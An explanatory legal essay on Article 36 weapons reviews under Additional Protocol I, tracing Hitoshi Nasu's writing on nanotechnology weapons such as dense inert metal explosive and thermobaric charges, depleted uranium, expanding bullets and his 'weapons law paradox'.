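# Hitoshi Nasu on the legal review of new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I

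## What Article 36 requires of states

Article 36 is a one-sentence provision of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the four Geneva Conventions of 1949. It requires a state to check, before fielding a new weapon, whether using it would break international law. Lawyers call this check an Article 36 review, or a weapons review. The duty is part of international humanitarian law, also known as the law of armed conflict. Most of that law governs conduct once fighting has begun, but Article 36 also applies in peacetime.

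Hitoshi Nasu is an international lawyer who has written for more than a decade on how such reviews deal with new technology. According to the Lieber Institute's *Announcement* (2021), he taught at the Australian National University from 2007 to 2017, then held a chair at the University of Exeter, and moved to the US Military Academy at West Point in 2021. West Point's profile *Hitoshi Nasu* lists him as a professor of law there and a member of its Lieber Institute for Law and Warfare. According to the University of Exeter's profile *Hitoshi Nasu*, his work on weapons technology began in 2009 with a project on military and security uses of nanotechnology, funded by the Australian Research Council.

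The idea of vetting weapons in advance is older than the Protocol. In the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, a group of states renounced small explosive projectiles and reserved the right to make further agreements as science improved their weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation behind the Geneva Conventions, treats that passage as the first treaty reference to assessing future weapons. Article 36 is the only other one. Lieutenant Colonel Justin McClelland wrote in 2003 that negotiators in the 1970s wanted it because bans on particular weapons or effects would achieve little unless somebody monitored what was under development. Article 36 made each state responsible for that monitoring. Sweden and the United States had already set up formal procedures in 1974.

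### The text, phrase by phrase

A state party that is working on or acquiring a new weapon must determine whether its use would violate the Protocol or other international law binding on that state. The drafters did not define the key terms, and Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, attributes much of the later disagreement to that omission. The most widely cited interpretation is in the ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006), which is non-binding guidance.

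The duty arises in the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a weapon, which covers procurement from first concept to entry into service. The ICRC advises a state that makes its own weapons to review them at the design stage, again during prototype testing, and in any case before it signs a production contract. A state that buys weapons should finish its review before it signs the purchase agreement, and it cannot rely on the manufacturer's opinion or another state's review. Starting early also makes financial sense, because procurement takes years and money spent on an unlawful weapon is wasted. Buchan reads "study" to include research that a state pays a company or university to do, and work on weapons meant for export. He accepts that a review at this stage can be lighter than later ones. Surveillance software built for the police comes within Article 36 once the state decides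 it has a military use.

"New" means new to the state. A rifle that other armies have carried for thirty years needs a review when a state first buys it. So does an existing weapon after it is modified, or after the state joins a treaty that may affect its legality. How large a modification has to be is less clear. The ICRC guide covers changes to a weapon's function and also, without qualification, later changes to a weapon that has already passed review. Buchan would require a new review only if the change is material. Under his test, a drone made lighter to save fuel needs no second review, but software needs one if it used to guard a state's own networks and can now pursue an attacker into the attacker's networks. His rule seems more workable, given how often armed forces alter their equipment, although the state still has to decide which changes are material.

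The review covers a "weapon, means or method of warfare". "Weapon" includes arms against people and arms against equipment, lethal or not. "Means" is broader, covering the weapons and systems that forces fight with, including equipment that harms nobody by itself. Under McClelland's definition, which later writers have adopted, such equipment counts if it has a direct impact on a force's offensive capability. Boulanin (2015), in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*, gives the example of a surveillance system, which needs a review if it collects and processes information for targeting. A method is a general way of using weapons and systems, such as high-altitude bombing, rather than the tactics of one patrol. Not all states accept the full breadth of the phrase. The United States reviews weapons and weapon systems but not means and methods more generally,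 and Germany declared on ratification that it would apply the Protocol's new rules to conventional weapons only.

The reviewer must ask whether using the weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". Read literally, "some" would rule out almost every weapon, because a soldier can misuse almost any of them. The ICRC's official commentary on the Protocol avoids this by limiting the question to the weapon's "normal or expected use". A state need not foresee every abuse, but it must consider both the weapon's design and how its forces plan to use it. The same weapon may therefore pass review for one use and fail for another.

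Finally, the state must check the weapon against "any other rule of international law" that binds it, which includes treaties other than the Protocol and customary rules. Customary rules are unwritten rules that states follow because they believe the law requires it. The ICRC's 2021 factsheet, *Legal Review of New Weapons*, mentions human rights law and environmental law as examples. Lawyers disagree about how far human rights law applies in war. Boulanin reports that Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom nevertheless see value in considering it, since their soldiers may carry the same weapons on peacekeeping missions, where they act more like police. Some states, including Norway and the United Kingdom, also consider how the law is likely to change. Article 36 does not require this, or any ethical or economic assessment.

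### The order of a review

Article 36 prescribes no procedure, so the usual sequence of review comes from the ICRC guide. A reviewer first establishes what the weapon is for, how accurate and reliable it is, what wounds it inflicts, and what it leaves in the soil and water. Lawyers cannot supply most of this information, and the ICRC wants doctors, engineers and environmental scientists involved. US Army regulations require the developer to run experiments, including wound ballistics studies, when the reviewing lawyer asks for them.

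The first legal question is whether a specific rule already bans or restricts the weapon. Treaties cover chemical and biological weapons, blinding lasers, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, among others, and customary law prohibits poison and bullets that expand in the body. The answer can differ from state to state. A party to the 1997 mine-ban convention has to reject an anti-personnel mine, while a state that has joined only the older protocol on mines might approve it with restrictions.

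If no specific rule applies, the reviewer turns to the general ones, starting with Article 35(2) of the Protocol, which bans weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". This rule protects fighters from harm beyond what military need can justify. The guide lists the relevant medical evidence: the expected size of wounds, the death rate in the field and later in hospital, any permanent alteration of the victim's body or mind, and whether an ordinary medical facility could treat the injury. The reviewer then weighs that evidence against the weapon's military purpose. States and scholars disagree about how to do this, and their disagreement matters a good deal for Nasu's writing on nanotechnology.

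The state must next determine whether the weapon is indiscriminate. Under Article 51(4), a weapon is indiscriminate if it cannot be directed at a specific military target or if its effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. A missile with very poor guidance would fail the first test, and a germ that spreads from soldiers to the nearest town would fail the second. Relevant factors include the weapon's failure rate, the area it covers and the danger it poses to civilians after the fighting.

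The environmental rule, in Articles 35(3) and 55, bans means and methods whose purpose or foreseeable result is "widespread, long-term and severe damage" to the natural environment. The damage must meet all three conditions, so the threshold is high. But the rule leaves no room for balancing the damage against military necessity (the need to defeat the enemy by lawful force), as Nasu (2012) points out in *Nanotechnology and challenges to international humanitarian law*. Its customary status is weaker, since the ICRC's study of customary law found that the United States appears to have objected to it persistently. Where no treaty or customary rule covers a weapon, the ICRC would still have the reviewer apply the Martens Clause, a passage in the Protocol and older treaties that invokes "the principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience". Buchan, however, thinks the clause only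 helps to interpret other rules.

In many reviews, the reviewer can approve a weapon on conditions rather than simply accept or reject it. The armed forces then write those conditions into their rules of engagement or operating procedures. The guide's example is a weapon with a very wide destructive radius, which may be lawful against a column in the desert but very hard to use lawfully against a target in a town. Incendiary weapons are another example, because customary law allows their use against people only if no less harmful weapon could feasibly put those people out of the fight (hors de combat). Sweden's ordinance lets its reviewing body press for a change of design, a different project or limits on use. If a weapon is unlawful in every circumstance, the ICRC holds that the law requires the state to halt the programme.

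### The weapon and the attack

An ordinary infantry rifle passes review because no treaty bans it, it causes no worse wounds than military need justifies, and a soldier can aim it at an enemy fighter. If a soldier later fires it at a civilian, that shot is a crime, but the reviewer made no mistake. The review applied weapons law, which determines whether a weapon is lawful at all, judged by its design and its normal, intended use. The soldier broke targeting law, which determines whether a particular attack is lawful. Targeting law requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, to refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and to take feasible precautions.

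Nasu wrote in 2012 that a review examines superfluous injury only in the "broad and general circumstances" of a weapon's intended use, while distinction, proportionality and precaution govern its use in a particular attack. The ICRC guide separates review from use less strictly. It includes proportionality among the rules a reviewer must consider, although it notes that commanders normally apply such rules case by case. Under the guide, the reviewer judges whether the weapon could comply in foreseeable situations. The two approaches give the same result for a rifle, but they can give different results for a weapon that selects its own targets, because its design settles part of what a soldier would otherwise decide.

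### Who is bound, and who complies

By Jevglevskaja's count in *International Law and Weapons Review*, the Protocol had 174 parties and 22 states remained outside it, including the United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Turkey. Two of these states, the United States and Israel, review their weapons anyway. The United States does so under Defense Department policy and has stated that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Israel told a UN meeting on autonomous weapons in 2016 that legal review was the best way to ensure that a state uses only lawful means of warfare, but it did not call review a legal duty.

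Whether states outside the Protocol have such a duty depends on customary law. The ICRC argues that they do, because a ban on using illegal weapons logically requires a state to find out which weapons are illegal. *The development of new anti-personnel weapons* (2017) argues from good faith, describing Article 36 as codifying an existing customary duty to carry out one's obligations honestly. Buchan finds the claim harder to sustain when tested against state practice. Courts have sometimes treated very wide membership of a treaty, which the Protocol has, as evidence of a parallel customary rule. But most parties appear not to comply with Article 36, and the two non-party states known to review their weapons have not accepted an obligation to do so.

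He finds a stronger legal basis in Article 1 common to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states "to respect and to ensure respect" for humanitarian law and also has customary force. A state can hardly ensure respect while giving its troops unchecked weapons. The resulting duty is narrower than Article 36 because it requires a check only before fielding, rather than from the first study onward, and only against humanitarian law. The evidence supports no broader duty for states outside the Protocol.

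Compliance among the parties is poor. In 2006 the ICRC could name nine states with review mechanisms, only six of which had shared the documents that set them up. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, or SIPRI (2017), still knew of only "a very limited number". Buchan, writing in 2026, repeats the familiar figure of fewer than 20, but he takes it from The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict*, an article from July 2019. Jevglevskaja has the best count, at least twenty, and she shows how she reached it:

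| Basis for inclusion | States |
|---|---|
| On the ICRC's 2006 list | Australia, Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom, the United States |
| Her own interviews with reviewing authorities | Austria, Canada, New Zealand, Switzerland |
| Indicated in talks on explosive remnants of war that they respect Article 36 | Argentina, Denmark, Mexico |
| Asserted compliance in talks on autonomous weapons | Finland, Italy, Russia |
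| Presented its approach publicly in 2016 | Israel |

Excluding the United States and Israel leaves eighteen parties out of 174, roughly one in ten. That count may be too high, because the evidence for several states is little more than a diplomat's assurance, or too low, because states tend to conduct reviews in secret. Other parties may be relying on reviews by their suppliers' governments, which the ICRC says is not enough. India has been sceptical of Article 36 reviews in general, and China and Brazil have been sceptical of their usefulness for autonomous weapons.

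Boulanin notes that no international body supervises these reviews. Parties to the Protocol must share their review procedures with one another, but they need not disclose the findings. In Australia, Belgium, Sweden and the United States the public can request review decisions under freedom-of-information laws, subject to exemptions for national security.

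## 2010–2012: reviewing weapons made with nanotechnology

Nanotechnology is the engineering of matter at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 billionths of a metre. At that size a material can behave very differently from a larger piece of it. It has much more surface for its weight, which makes it more reactive, and its particles can move around inside the body. Armed forces wanted nanomaterials for lighter armour, faster missiles and stronger explosives, and by 2008 the US Defense Department was spending about $460 million a year on the research. Toxicologists had found that some of the particles inflamed and scarred the lungs of laboratory animals.

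In 2010 Nasu and Thomas Faunce, a university colleague with posts in law and medicine, asked in *Nanotechnology and the International Law of Weaponry* whether international law could deal with weapons made with nanotechnology. They defined a nano-weapon broadly, as any device that uses nanotechnology to harm people or any weapon whose lethality comes from harm at the nanoscale. The second part of the definition also covers weapons made without nanotechnology, including some that turn to very fine dust on impact.

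### Narrow treaties, broad principles

Nasu and Faunce argued that the law regulates such weapons poorly in two opposite ways. First, treaties on particular weapons are under-inclusive. States have usually agreed to them only after a weapon appeared, and have decided what to give up largely by its military usefulness. These treaties cover nanotechnology when it is used to make something they already regulate, such as a blinding laser or a toxic chemical, but none deals with nanomaterials themselves. They also bind only their parties. Customary law may bind other states when a weapon is old, but a new weapon has no record of state practice from which a custom could develop.

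They call the general principles over-inclusive because the principles apply to every weapon, but in terms so broad that a lawyer can seldom tell from them whether a particular one is lawful. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, for instance, the International Court of Justice accepted that the principles applied but declined to find the use of nuclear weapons unlawful in all circumstances. "Indeterminacy", a word they also use, describes this problem better than "over-inclusive", since their complaint is not really that the principles ban too much.

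Nasu and Faunce thought states' own Article 36 reviewers were badly equipped to assess nano-weapons. Article 36 offers little practical guidance on how to do so. State practice was "patchy", and even where a formal procedure existed, only a handful of defence-ministry experts took part, and they published little. Nasu and Faunce wrote that experts on military payrolls "monopolise the informational inputs". Their source for that claim dates from 1971, six years before Article 36 was adopted, and they gave no example of a review that had gone wrong.

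### The case of dense inert metal explosive

Nasu and Faunce's main test case was dense inert metal explosive (DIME), which the US Air Force developed to kill within a small radius. When it detonates, its carbon-fibre casing breaks into tiny, non-lethal fibres and the charge throws out a superheated powder of tungsten alloy. The powder burns and destroys everything within about four metres, but air resistance slows it so quickly that people further away may escape. Israel reportedly used DIME in Gaza and southern Lebanon in 2006, and in Gaza again in January 2009. It is uncertain whether DIME is a nano-weapon, as Nasu and Faunce say only that the powder may be nanoscale.

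A reviewer first looks for a specific ban, and the one most likely to apply is the 1980 protocol on non-detectable fragments. It prohibits any weapon whose primary effect is to injure by fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the human body. States wanted to prevent wounds that have no military use and are hard to treat, such as those from a projectile filled with broken glass. When they adopted the protocol, no state owned such a weapon or expected to want one. But William Boothby, a former Royal Air Force lawyer, has observed that the protocol can also cover later inventions because it defines the banned weapons by their effects. Nasu and Faunce argued that it covers DIME because the dust kills and maims while leaving little trace, and medical staff cannot readily find or remove the particles.

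A defender of the weapon has a good argument from the protocol's text, because tungsten is a dense metal and X-rays could still detect the particles, however difficult that might be in practice. Nasu and Faunce acknowledged this but answered that the protocol's context and purpose should prevail over a literal reading. They did not address another textual problem, which is that the ban applies only if the fragments are the primary cause of injury. They themselves described DIME as acting "by blast", and if the blast causes most of the injuries, the undetectable dust is only a side effect. Leins (2020), in *International Law Applicable to the Use of Nanomaterials in War*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Melbourne, also bases the answer on the weapon's main function, and notes the US view that a weapon with plastic parts is lawful if the plastic is not part of what primarily injures.

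Nasu and Faunce first called it "arguable" that Israel, a party to the protocol, had broken it, but later in the same article they wrote of DIME's "conspicuous illegality". The more cautious claim is better supported. They also noted that few authoritative critics had accused Israel on this ground.

If the protocol does not apply, the reviewer turns to the general rule against superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. DIME wounds are severe and may also have late effects. In a 2005 experiment, embedded fragments of weapons-grade tungsten alloy quickly caused aggressive tumours in rats. Nasu and Faunce thought the general rule was arguably enough on its own to ban DIME. They also recognised that a state would defend the weapon by arguing that it spares bystanders when the target is hiding in a crowded area.

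That defence does not fit the rule well, because the rule protects fighters and the benefit goes to civilians. The rule does not settle whether a reviewer should count that benefit as part of the weapon's military purpose. A reviewer who counts it may accept terrible wounds for the people inside the four metres, while one who ignores it may reject DIME and leave the air force with a larger bomb that kills more bystanders.

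### What counts as unnecessary suffering

Lawyers disagree about whether intention matters in deciding if a weapon causes unnecessary suffering, partly because the English wording of the rule has varied. The Hague rules of 1899 and 1907 used the same French phrase, but the 1899 translation banned weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury", while the 1907 translation banned weapons "calculated to cause unnecessary suffering", which suggests that intention matters. Additional Protocol I went back to "of a nature to cause", but the disagreement continued. Some lawyers look at the main purpose for which the designers made the weapon, as states generally did at the UN conference on conventional weapons in 1979–1980. Others read the rule together with Article 36 and look at the effects of the weapon's normal or expected use. Under the second reading, a weapon designed to spare civilians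 could still be unlawful because of its residue.

Lawyers also disagree about what to compare the harm with. On the dominant view, the reviewer balances the suffering against the military necessity of choosing that weapon. Government experts broadly shared this view at a 1974 conference in Lucerne. Critics object that it leaves armed forces to judge their own needs. These critics would compare the harm with what is needed to put a soldier hors de combat for the rest of the fighting.

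Nasu and Faunce doubted that even this stricter test avoids relying on military judgement. In 1899 Britain opposed a ban on expanding "dum-dum" bullets. Its delegate argued that an ordinary rifle bullet would not stop the tribesmen British soldiers fought in colonial wars. Without a specific ban, British officers could have kept using the bullets and argued that nothing less would disable the enemy.

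By 2012 Nasu had combined the two disagreements. He paired design purpose with balancing and called this the subjective approach, and he treated the comparison with disabling harm as more objective. But design purpose and balancing need not go together. A reviewer can start from a weapon's actual effects and then weigh them against military necessity, which is roughly what the ICRC's guide recommends.

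His example was a thermobaric explosive with nanoscale ingredients. Thermobaric weapons burn their fuel with oxygen from the surrounding air, and the hot blast travels round corners into bunkers and caves. Nasu thought a state could well justify such a weapon under a balancing test, by arguing that the need to reach insurgents inside a hardened compound outweighs the severe suffering the blast and burns would cause them. Under the stricter test, the state could reach the opposite conclusion.

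"Injury" and "suffering" may also differ in meaning: injury is immediate physical damage, whereas suffering can include permanent damage or disfigurement. Nasu considered extending "suffering" to harm that appears after the war ends, such as disease from toxic particles. He found some support in the talks that led to the ban on blinding lasers, where the long-term effect of blinded veterans on society reportedly influenced the negotiators.

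This support is fairly weak because those negotiators were writing a new treaty, so their concerns do not establish that the general rule already covers delayed harm. Blindness from a laser is also immediate and has an obvious cause. Nasu accepted that proving which substance caused a lung disease that appears years later would be "a formidable task" because toxic substances interact.

### Environmental damage and the conduct of attacks

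Harm that does not count as suffering might still come under Article 35(3), the rule on environmental damage. Nasu thought it debatable whether nanoparticles could reach its high threshold. To support the view that they could, he pointed out that they can travel far by attaching to other airborne particles and that, unlike chemical agents, they do not dissolve or biodegrade. But his notes also cite an experiment in which clumping limited exposure. If nanoparticles did reach the threshold, the weapon would be prohibited regardless of military need. The standard is what the state "should have known", so a government cannot excuse itself by failing to look into a risk. But Nasu found it unclear how much knowledge the standard demands when scientists have not reached a conclusion.

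Much of the 2012 article concerns attacks rather than weapons, including ordinary bombing that could release nanomaterials from civilian buildings. On distinction, Nasu warned that if soldiers fired from among civilians under near-perfect optical camouflage, the enemy would be unable to tell whom to shoot at. He also noted that solar plants built with nanomaterials lack the special protection given to dams and nuclear power stations. On proportionality, he asked whether commanders must count illness that emerges long after an attack, and expected them to face a "fog of science". On precaution, he thought it unrealistic to expect a commander to call off an attack over an uncertain toxic risk. He put more hope in peacetime regulation that takes war into account, citing cancer deaths among people exposed to dust from the buildings that collapsed in New York in the attacks of 11 September 2001.

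Nasu closed with three concerns. It was unclear how much a state must know about toxic effects when it assesses a weapon or plans an attack. There was no clear guidance on how far health and environmental effects count when they fall below the Article 35(3) threshold. The rules on distinction and precautions would also become harder to sustain unless national regulators prepared for wartime releases of nanomaterials. The call for new international oversight of nano-weapons, prominent in 2010, no longer appeared, and within a few years he concluded that weapons law has no gap in this area.

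### Deciding on inconclusive evidence

In 2010 a reviewer had very little evidence about the toxicity of nanomaterials. Nasu and Faunce reported that there was no effective way to monitor exposure to engineered nanoparticles, and that crucial long-term studies in live animals had yet to appear. Two years later Nasu cited "compelling" evidence against particular materials, among them multi-walled carbon nanotubes and particles of silver, titanium dioxide, cobalt and nickel, but no conclusive toxicity profile for nanomaterials in general. Later evidence has also concerned individual materials. Leins cites a 2016 study, led by Barbara Maher, which found magnetite nanoparticles in human brains that matched particles from urban air pollution. In 2020 Leins still described the toxicity research as nascent. Findings from cell cultures, mice and polluted cities also do little to help a reviewer estimate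 the dose that a soldier or a nearby resident would inhale after an explosion.

The nearest precedent is depleted uranium, a dense by-product of uranium enrichment that armies adopted to pierce the armour of Soviet tanks. According to Nasu and Faunce, governments seem to have recognised the health risks in the 1970s but regarded them as insignificant. Armed forces later fired it in Iraq, Bosnia, Kosovo and reportedly Afghanistan. The unnecessary-suffering rule was little help, because lawyers had traditionally applied it to weapons aimed at people and not to anti-tank rounds that also injure the crew. Some states gave up the munitions, and in 2008 the European Parliament called for a global ban. Tungsten alloy, which is itself a suspected cancer risk, began to replace them.

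Nasu and Faunce wrote that mounting evidence indicated the "intrinsic illegality" of depleted uranium weapons, but conceded in the same sentence that the science was inconclusive. These claims conflict unless the law forbids weapons on suspicion. In 2010 they reported that no one had established a causal link between depleted uranium and Gulf War syndrome. By 2012 Nasu described the syndrome as "thought to be caused" by toxic chemicals from these weapons, but he supported this only with evidence of depleted uranium's hazards in general.

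To deal with uncertainty, Nasu and Faunce proposed using the precautionary principle from environmental law. The armed forces would have to show that a new weapon is safe enough, rather than its potential victims having to show that it is harmful. They wanted an independent body to make the decision instead of the existing Article 36 review, in which a state applying a weak form of the principle could approve a dangerous weapon simply because no substitute was as cheap. They admitted finding little sign that states applied the principle to depleted uranium.

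They outlined several ways to bring in outsiders:

- Clearer guidance for Article 36 reviews, with a uniform reporting system so that independent groups could check the technical information.
- A transnational institution of governments, scientists and interest groups to train reviewers and harmonise their work.
- An independent technical secretariat of scientific organisations, able to penalise those who ignored its guidelines and reward those who supplied test data.

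Nasu and Faunce thought it highly unlikely that states would accept independent international scrutiny, and the conference that drafted Additional Protocol I had already voted down a permanent review committee. The campaign group Article 36 (2017), named after the provision, found that no multilateral body reviewed developments in science and technology for conventional weapons. Better guidance and reporting would require the least of states, but even these depend on states being willing to publish.

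An earlier attempt to make the law more objective had also failed. In the late 1990s the ICRC supported the SIrUS project (for "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering"), conceived by Robin Coupland, a former war surgeon. The project used medical data to establish a baseline of the injuries that conventional weapons cause, and treated any other foreseeable effect as superfluous. Governments and many experts objected. Leins considers the project academically sound and reports that some states disliked having the rule quantified. Nasu and Faunce concluded that any such criteria will run into difficulty if they leave out the military considerations that matter to governments. With the baseline, a reviewer of nanomaterials would no longer have had to weigh a tumour that develops late against military need, but would still have had to foresee it.

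### Reviewing one weapon at a time

Boothby argued in 2013 that a legal review is most unlikely to cover nanotechnology as such. The lawyer will assess a particular shell or explosive, and will need more scientific advice than before if it contains a nanomaterial. This narrower question is more manageable because scientists can test the material in the form in which the weapon releases it.

Leins takes the same approach to three technologies: thermobaric weapons with nanomaterials, genetic modification, and optogenetics, which uses light to control genetically altered nerve cells. She works through the law that an Article 36 review of each would have to cover. She would treat every weapon containing nanomaterials as new, so it would always need a review. She finds that the treaty on biological weapons already forbids hostile use of genetic modification and optogenetics, so a reviewer can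 reject such weapons without evidence about toxic particles.

Thermobaric weapons are harder to review. Nanoscale fuel has more surface area to react, and one experimental charge delivered 40 to 45 per cent more total impulse than a reference charge. Leins considers each treaty in turn. The fuel can be poisonous if it fails to ignite, but a force would break the chemical weapons treaty only by deliberately using it as a poison. The protocol on incendiary weapons covers weapons designed primarily to burn, whereas thermobaric weapons work mainly by blast. For the same reason, the protocol on non-detectable fragments is unlikely to apply.

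Under the general rule, Leins finds that using these weapons in bunkers would "almost inevitably" cause superfluous injury, though she allows that it could be lawful in very specific circumstances. Nasu had thought a state could well justify the same kind of weapon against much the same target. Ordinary thermobaric weapons raise the same question, so the nanomaterial does not explain this difference. The old dispute over unnecessary suffering matters more here than the new science. Nanoscale fuel might help a state comply if it allowed a smaller weapon with a more confined blast.

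Leins leaves only the issue of toxic residue open in her review, and she wants states to reconsider a weapon when new evidence of harm emerges. That is probably the best a reviewer can do under the present rules. Article 35(2) covers weapons "of a nature to cause" the forbidden suffering, and Article 35(3) covers damage that a state intends or "may" expect, so a bare suspicion is not enough to reject a weapon. The reviewer can still insist on tests, attach conditions and review the weapon again later, though diseases that take years to develop may appear only after troops have used it. Leins also wants advice from scientists independent of those proposing the weapon, because most knowledge of toxicity lies in the civilian sector. This would help break the military monopoly on information that Nasu and Faunce complained of, and a state could do it without waiting for a new international body.

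## 2014–2015: Nasu's "weapons law paradox"

In 2014 Nasu and Robert McLaughlin, another international lawyer, edited *New Technologies and the Law of Armed Conflict*, a collection with chapters on nanotechnology, autonomous weapons and unmanned naval vehicles. In 2010 Nasu and Faunce had wanted new international regulation because they thought existing law covered nano-weapons poorly. In *Nanotechnology and the Future of the Law of Weaponry* (2015), Nasu asked instead whether the existing bans would still make sense once nanotechnology had made weapons smaller and more precise.

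### No gap to exploit

Nasu now found no loophole in weapons law that a state could exploit with nanotechnology. The conventions on biological and chemical weapons cover whole classes of weapon, so they apply regardless of how a weapon is made. Robert Pinson, another lawyer, had argued that the biological convention covers only organisms and living products, which would leave out synthetic ones. Nasu cited the negotiating record in reply. To avoid a loophole, Sweden had proposed a definition that included toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", and the final text adopted it. The general principles of weapons law still apply to weapons that no treaty covers.

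These are the same vague principles that he and Faunce had criticised, and he still conceded "a degree of indeterminacy". But he now thought lawyers could deal with it by debating how the rules apply to each weapon. He also concentrated on different weapons, mainly miniature drones, self-guiding bullets and lasers, and gave toxic residue only a few lines. He set aside microscopic robots and micro-fusion bombs as unfeasible for the foreseeable future, and thought autonomous weapons able to comply with targeting law were decades away.

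His reading of the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers changed too. The protocol bans lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whether as their only combat function or as one of several. Nasu and Faunce had thought it likely to cover extremely powerful nanotechnology lasers that worked in visible light. In 2015 Nasu concluded that it does not ban the solid-state laser the US Navy had announced for the USS Ponce, even if that laser blinds someone, because it was not designed to do so. The two statements concern different lasers, so they do not strictly conflict, but Nasu now relied on the laser's purpose, as the text requires, rather than on its power and wavelength.

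### How bans and principles come apart

The laser also illustrates Nasu's first premise, that treaties usually define a banned weapon by its construction and characteristics, while under the general principles a weapon's legality depends on its effects. A weapon can therefore have the effects a treaty was meant to prevent without fitting the treaty's definition.

His second premise is that states settle those definitions by bargaining. They weigh strategy, cost and politics, and often act only after some event has turned the public against a weapon. In January 1995, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, the US delegation still opposed any protocol on blinding lasers. The protocol agreed nine months later did not ban lasers used against optical equipment. In *Unnecessary Suffering, the Red Cross and Tactical Laser Weapons*, Carnahan (1996) recounts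 that the ICRC had taken a broader view in May 1995, agreeing that blinding as a method of warfare is itself a superfluous injury. On that view, a laser could satisfy the protocol and still fail an Article 36 review under the general rule against such injury.

Nasu's example of bargaining is the 400-gram limit in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. *Old Laws, New Bullets* (Trobec, 2026) describes how it came about. Armies had used explosive rifle bullets to destroy ammunition cases and find the range of a target. In 1867 Russia modified its bullet so that it would also explode on hitting soft tissue, and Tsar Alexander II then called for an international rule. Prussia wanted wider talks, but Britain and France resisted a broader ban. Some historians attribute Britain's position to the size of its army, which was the smallest among the great powers and relied on better technology to make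 up for its numbers.

The delegates renounced any projectile under 400 grams that was explosive or carried inflammable material. The limit roughly separated rifle ammunition from artillery shells, and armies thought they could do without such projectiles for rifles but not for artillery. A 399-gram projectile does not cause a worse wound than a 401-gram one. The *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles* records that the delegates fixed "technical limits" by common agreement. It binds parties only in wars among themselves.

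Nasu's third premise is that technology and military needs then change while the treaty stays the same. Aircraft and armoured vehicles made armies want small explosive rounds, which spread with little protest after the First World War. Trobec notes that 40-millimetre grenades have been in wide use since the Vietnam War. The customary rule has narrowed as a result. In *Exploding Bullets (Rule 78)*, a chapter of the ICRC's study of customary law, Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012) state it as a ban on the "anti-personnel use of bullets which explode within the human body", with no mention of weight. Tom Ruys, a lawyer who studied the XM25, a US weapon firing rounds that burst in the air at a set distance, suggested that custom mostly limits explosive bullets meant for a single enemy. State practice thus brought the ban closer to its original purpose without a new treaty.

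Nasu derived the weapons law paradox from these premises: treaties ban some weapons that might be lawful under the general principles, but not others that might violate them. He expected nanotechnology to produce more cases of both.

The argument's second premise is weak. If the 400-gram line was arbitrary from the start, the ban and the principle already differed in 1868, and later technology only made the difference more visible. Nasu partly allowed for this by limiting his claim to treaties that lawyers regard as applications of the general principles.

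He also gave much less support for one half of the paradox than for the other. His worked examples are weapons that a treaty bans but the principles might permit. For weapons that the principles prohibit but no treaty covers, he only cited other writers on depleted uranium and on flechettes, which are small metal darts. He also misleadingly called such weapons "unregulated". A reviewer who finds that a weapon causes superfluous injury must reject it whether or not a treaty names it. The problem is that there is no agreement that these weapons cause such injury.

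### Expanding bullets

The Hague Declaration of 1899 bans bullets that expand or flatten easily in the body. *Expanding Bullets (Rule 77)*, another chapter of the ICRC's customary law study, treats the ban as binding on all states. Longuet (2016) reports in *Permitted for law enforcement purposes but prohibited in the conduct of hostilities* that the ordinary British .303 bullet kept its shape and gave up about 20 per cent of its energy as it passed through a body. The modified "dum-dum" version flattened and gave up about 80 per cent, causing a much larger wound. Trobec explains that a ban had only recently become practical, because older bullets were soft lead and all tended to expand. Smokeless powder forced armies to adopt bullets with hard metal jackets, and these generally held together.

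Police forces now prefer expanding bullets because they stop a person faster and tend to stay in the body instead of hitting a bystander. Nasu argued that soldiers may need them for the same reasons, for instance against terrorists in a crowded district or aboard a civilian aircraft. A weapon that states had rejected as needlessly cruel would then have a strong military justification.

Longuet answers that the two kinds of ammunition are hardly comparable. The British dum-dum left the barrel with 3,136 joules of energy, while a common police pistol round carries about 490. With surgical care, about 12 per cent of people die from a 500-joule abdominal wound, compared with more than half from a 3,000-joule wound. So police practice does not show that expanding rifle bullets have become acceptable. Nasu's aircraft example is also weaker than it looks, because many such operations are law enforcement,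 to which the ban does not apply.

Yet Longuet's figures support the paradox in another way. The 1899 text covers expanding pistol bullets as well as expanding rifle bullets, even though the pistol bullets may cause no superfluous injury, but it does not cover jacketed bullets that tumble inside the body. Some of these cause wounds much like those from dum-dums. Expanding bullets thus illustrate both halves of the paradox, and the tumbling bullet is a better example of the neglected half than any Nasu gave. Longuet accepts that a ban based on effects would be better law. Switzerland once proposed such a ban on bullets that release more than 20 joules per centimetre over the first 15 centimetres of tissue when fired from 25 metres or more.

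### Two meanings of humanity

Lawyers often describe the law of war as a balance between military necessity and humanity. Nasu argued that "humanity" has two meanings here. One is the protection of civilians, which he traced to the US Lieber Code of 1863 and its principle that armies should spare the "unarmed citizen". The other is the protection of fighters from useless suffering or inevitable death, which comes from the preamble to the St Petersburg Declaration.

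A precise weapon can protect civilians while causing worse injuries to its target. Nasu imagined a munition that explodes inside the target's body and harms nobody else, even in a crowd. Customary law forbids such a munition because it causes superfluous injury. A state could defend it, as it could defend dense inert metal explosive, by arguing that sparing civilians is part of the military need for it, but the target would still suffer the injury. Nasu did not think current law permits that trade-off, but he thought it might come to do so if states, over time, stopped treating such a munition as a breach of the rule.

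Trobec's account of why explosive bullets are unlawful gives a reason to resist that change. An ordinary bullet wounds through the energy of its impact. An explosive bullet adds a second source of energy, although the impact alone would already have disabled the person. On this reasoning, the second wound is useless no matter how few bystanders the munition endangers. A defender of the munition would have to show that an ordinary bullet could not disable the person with as little risk to bystanders.

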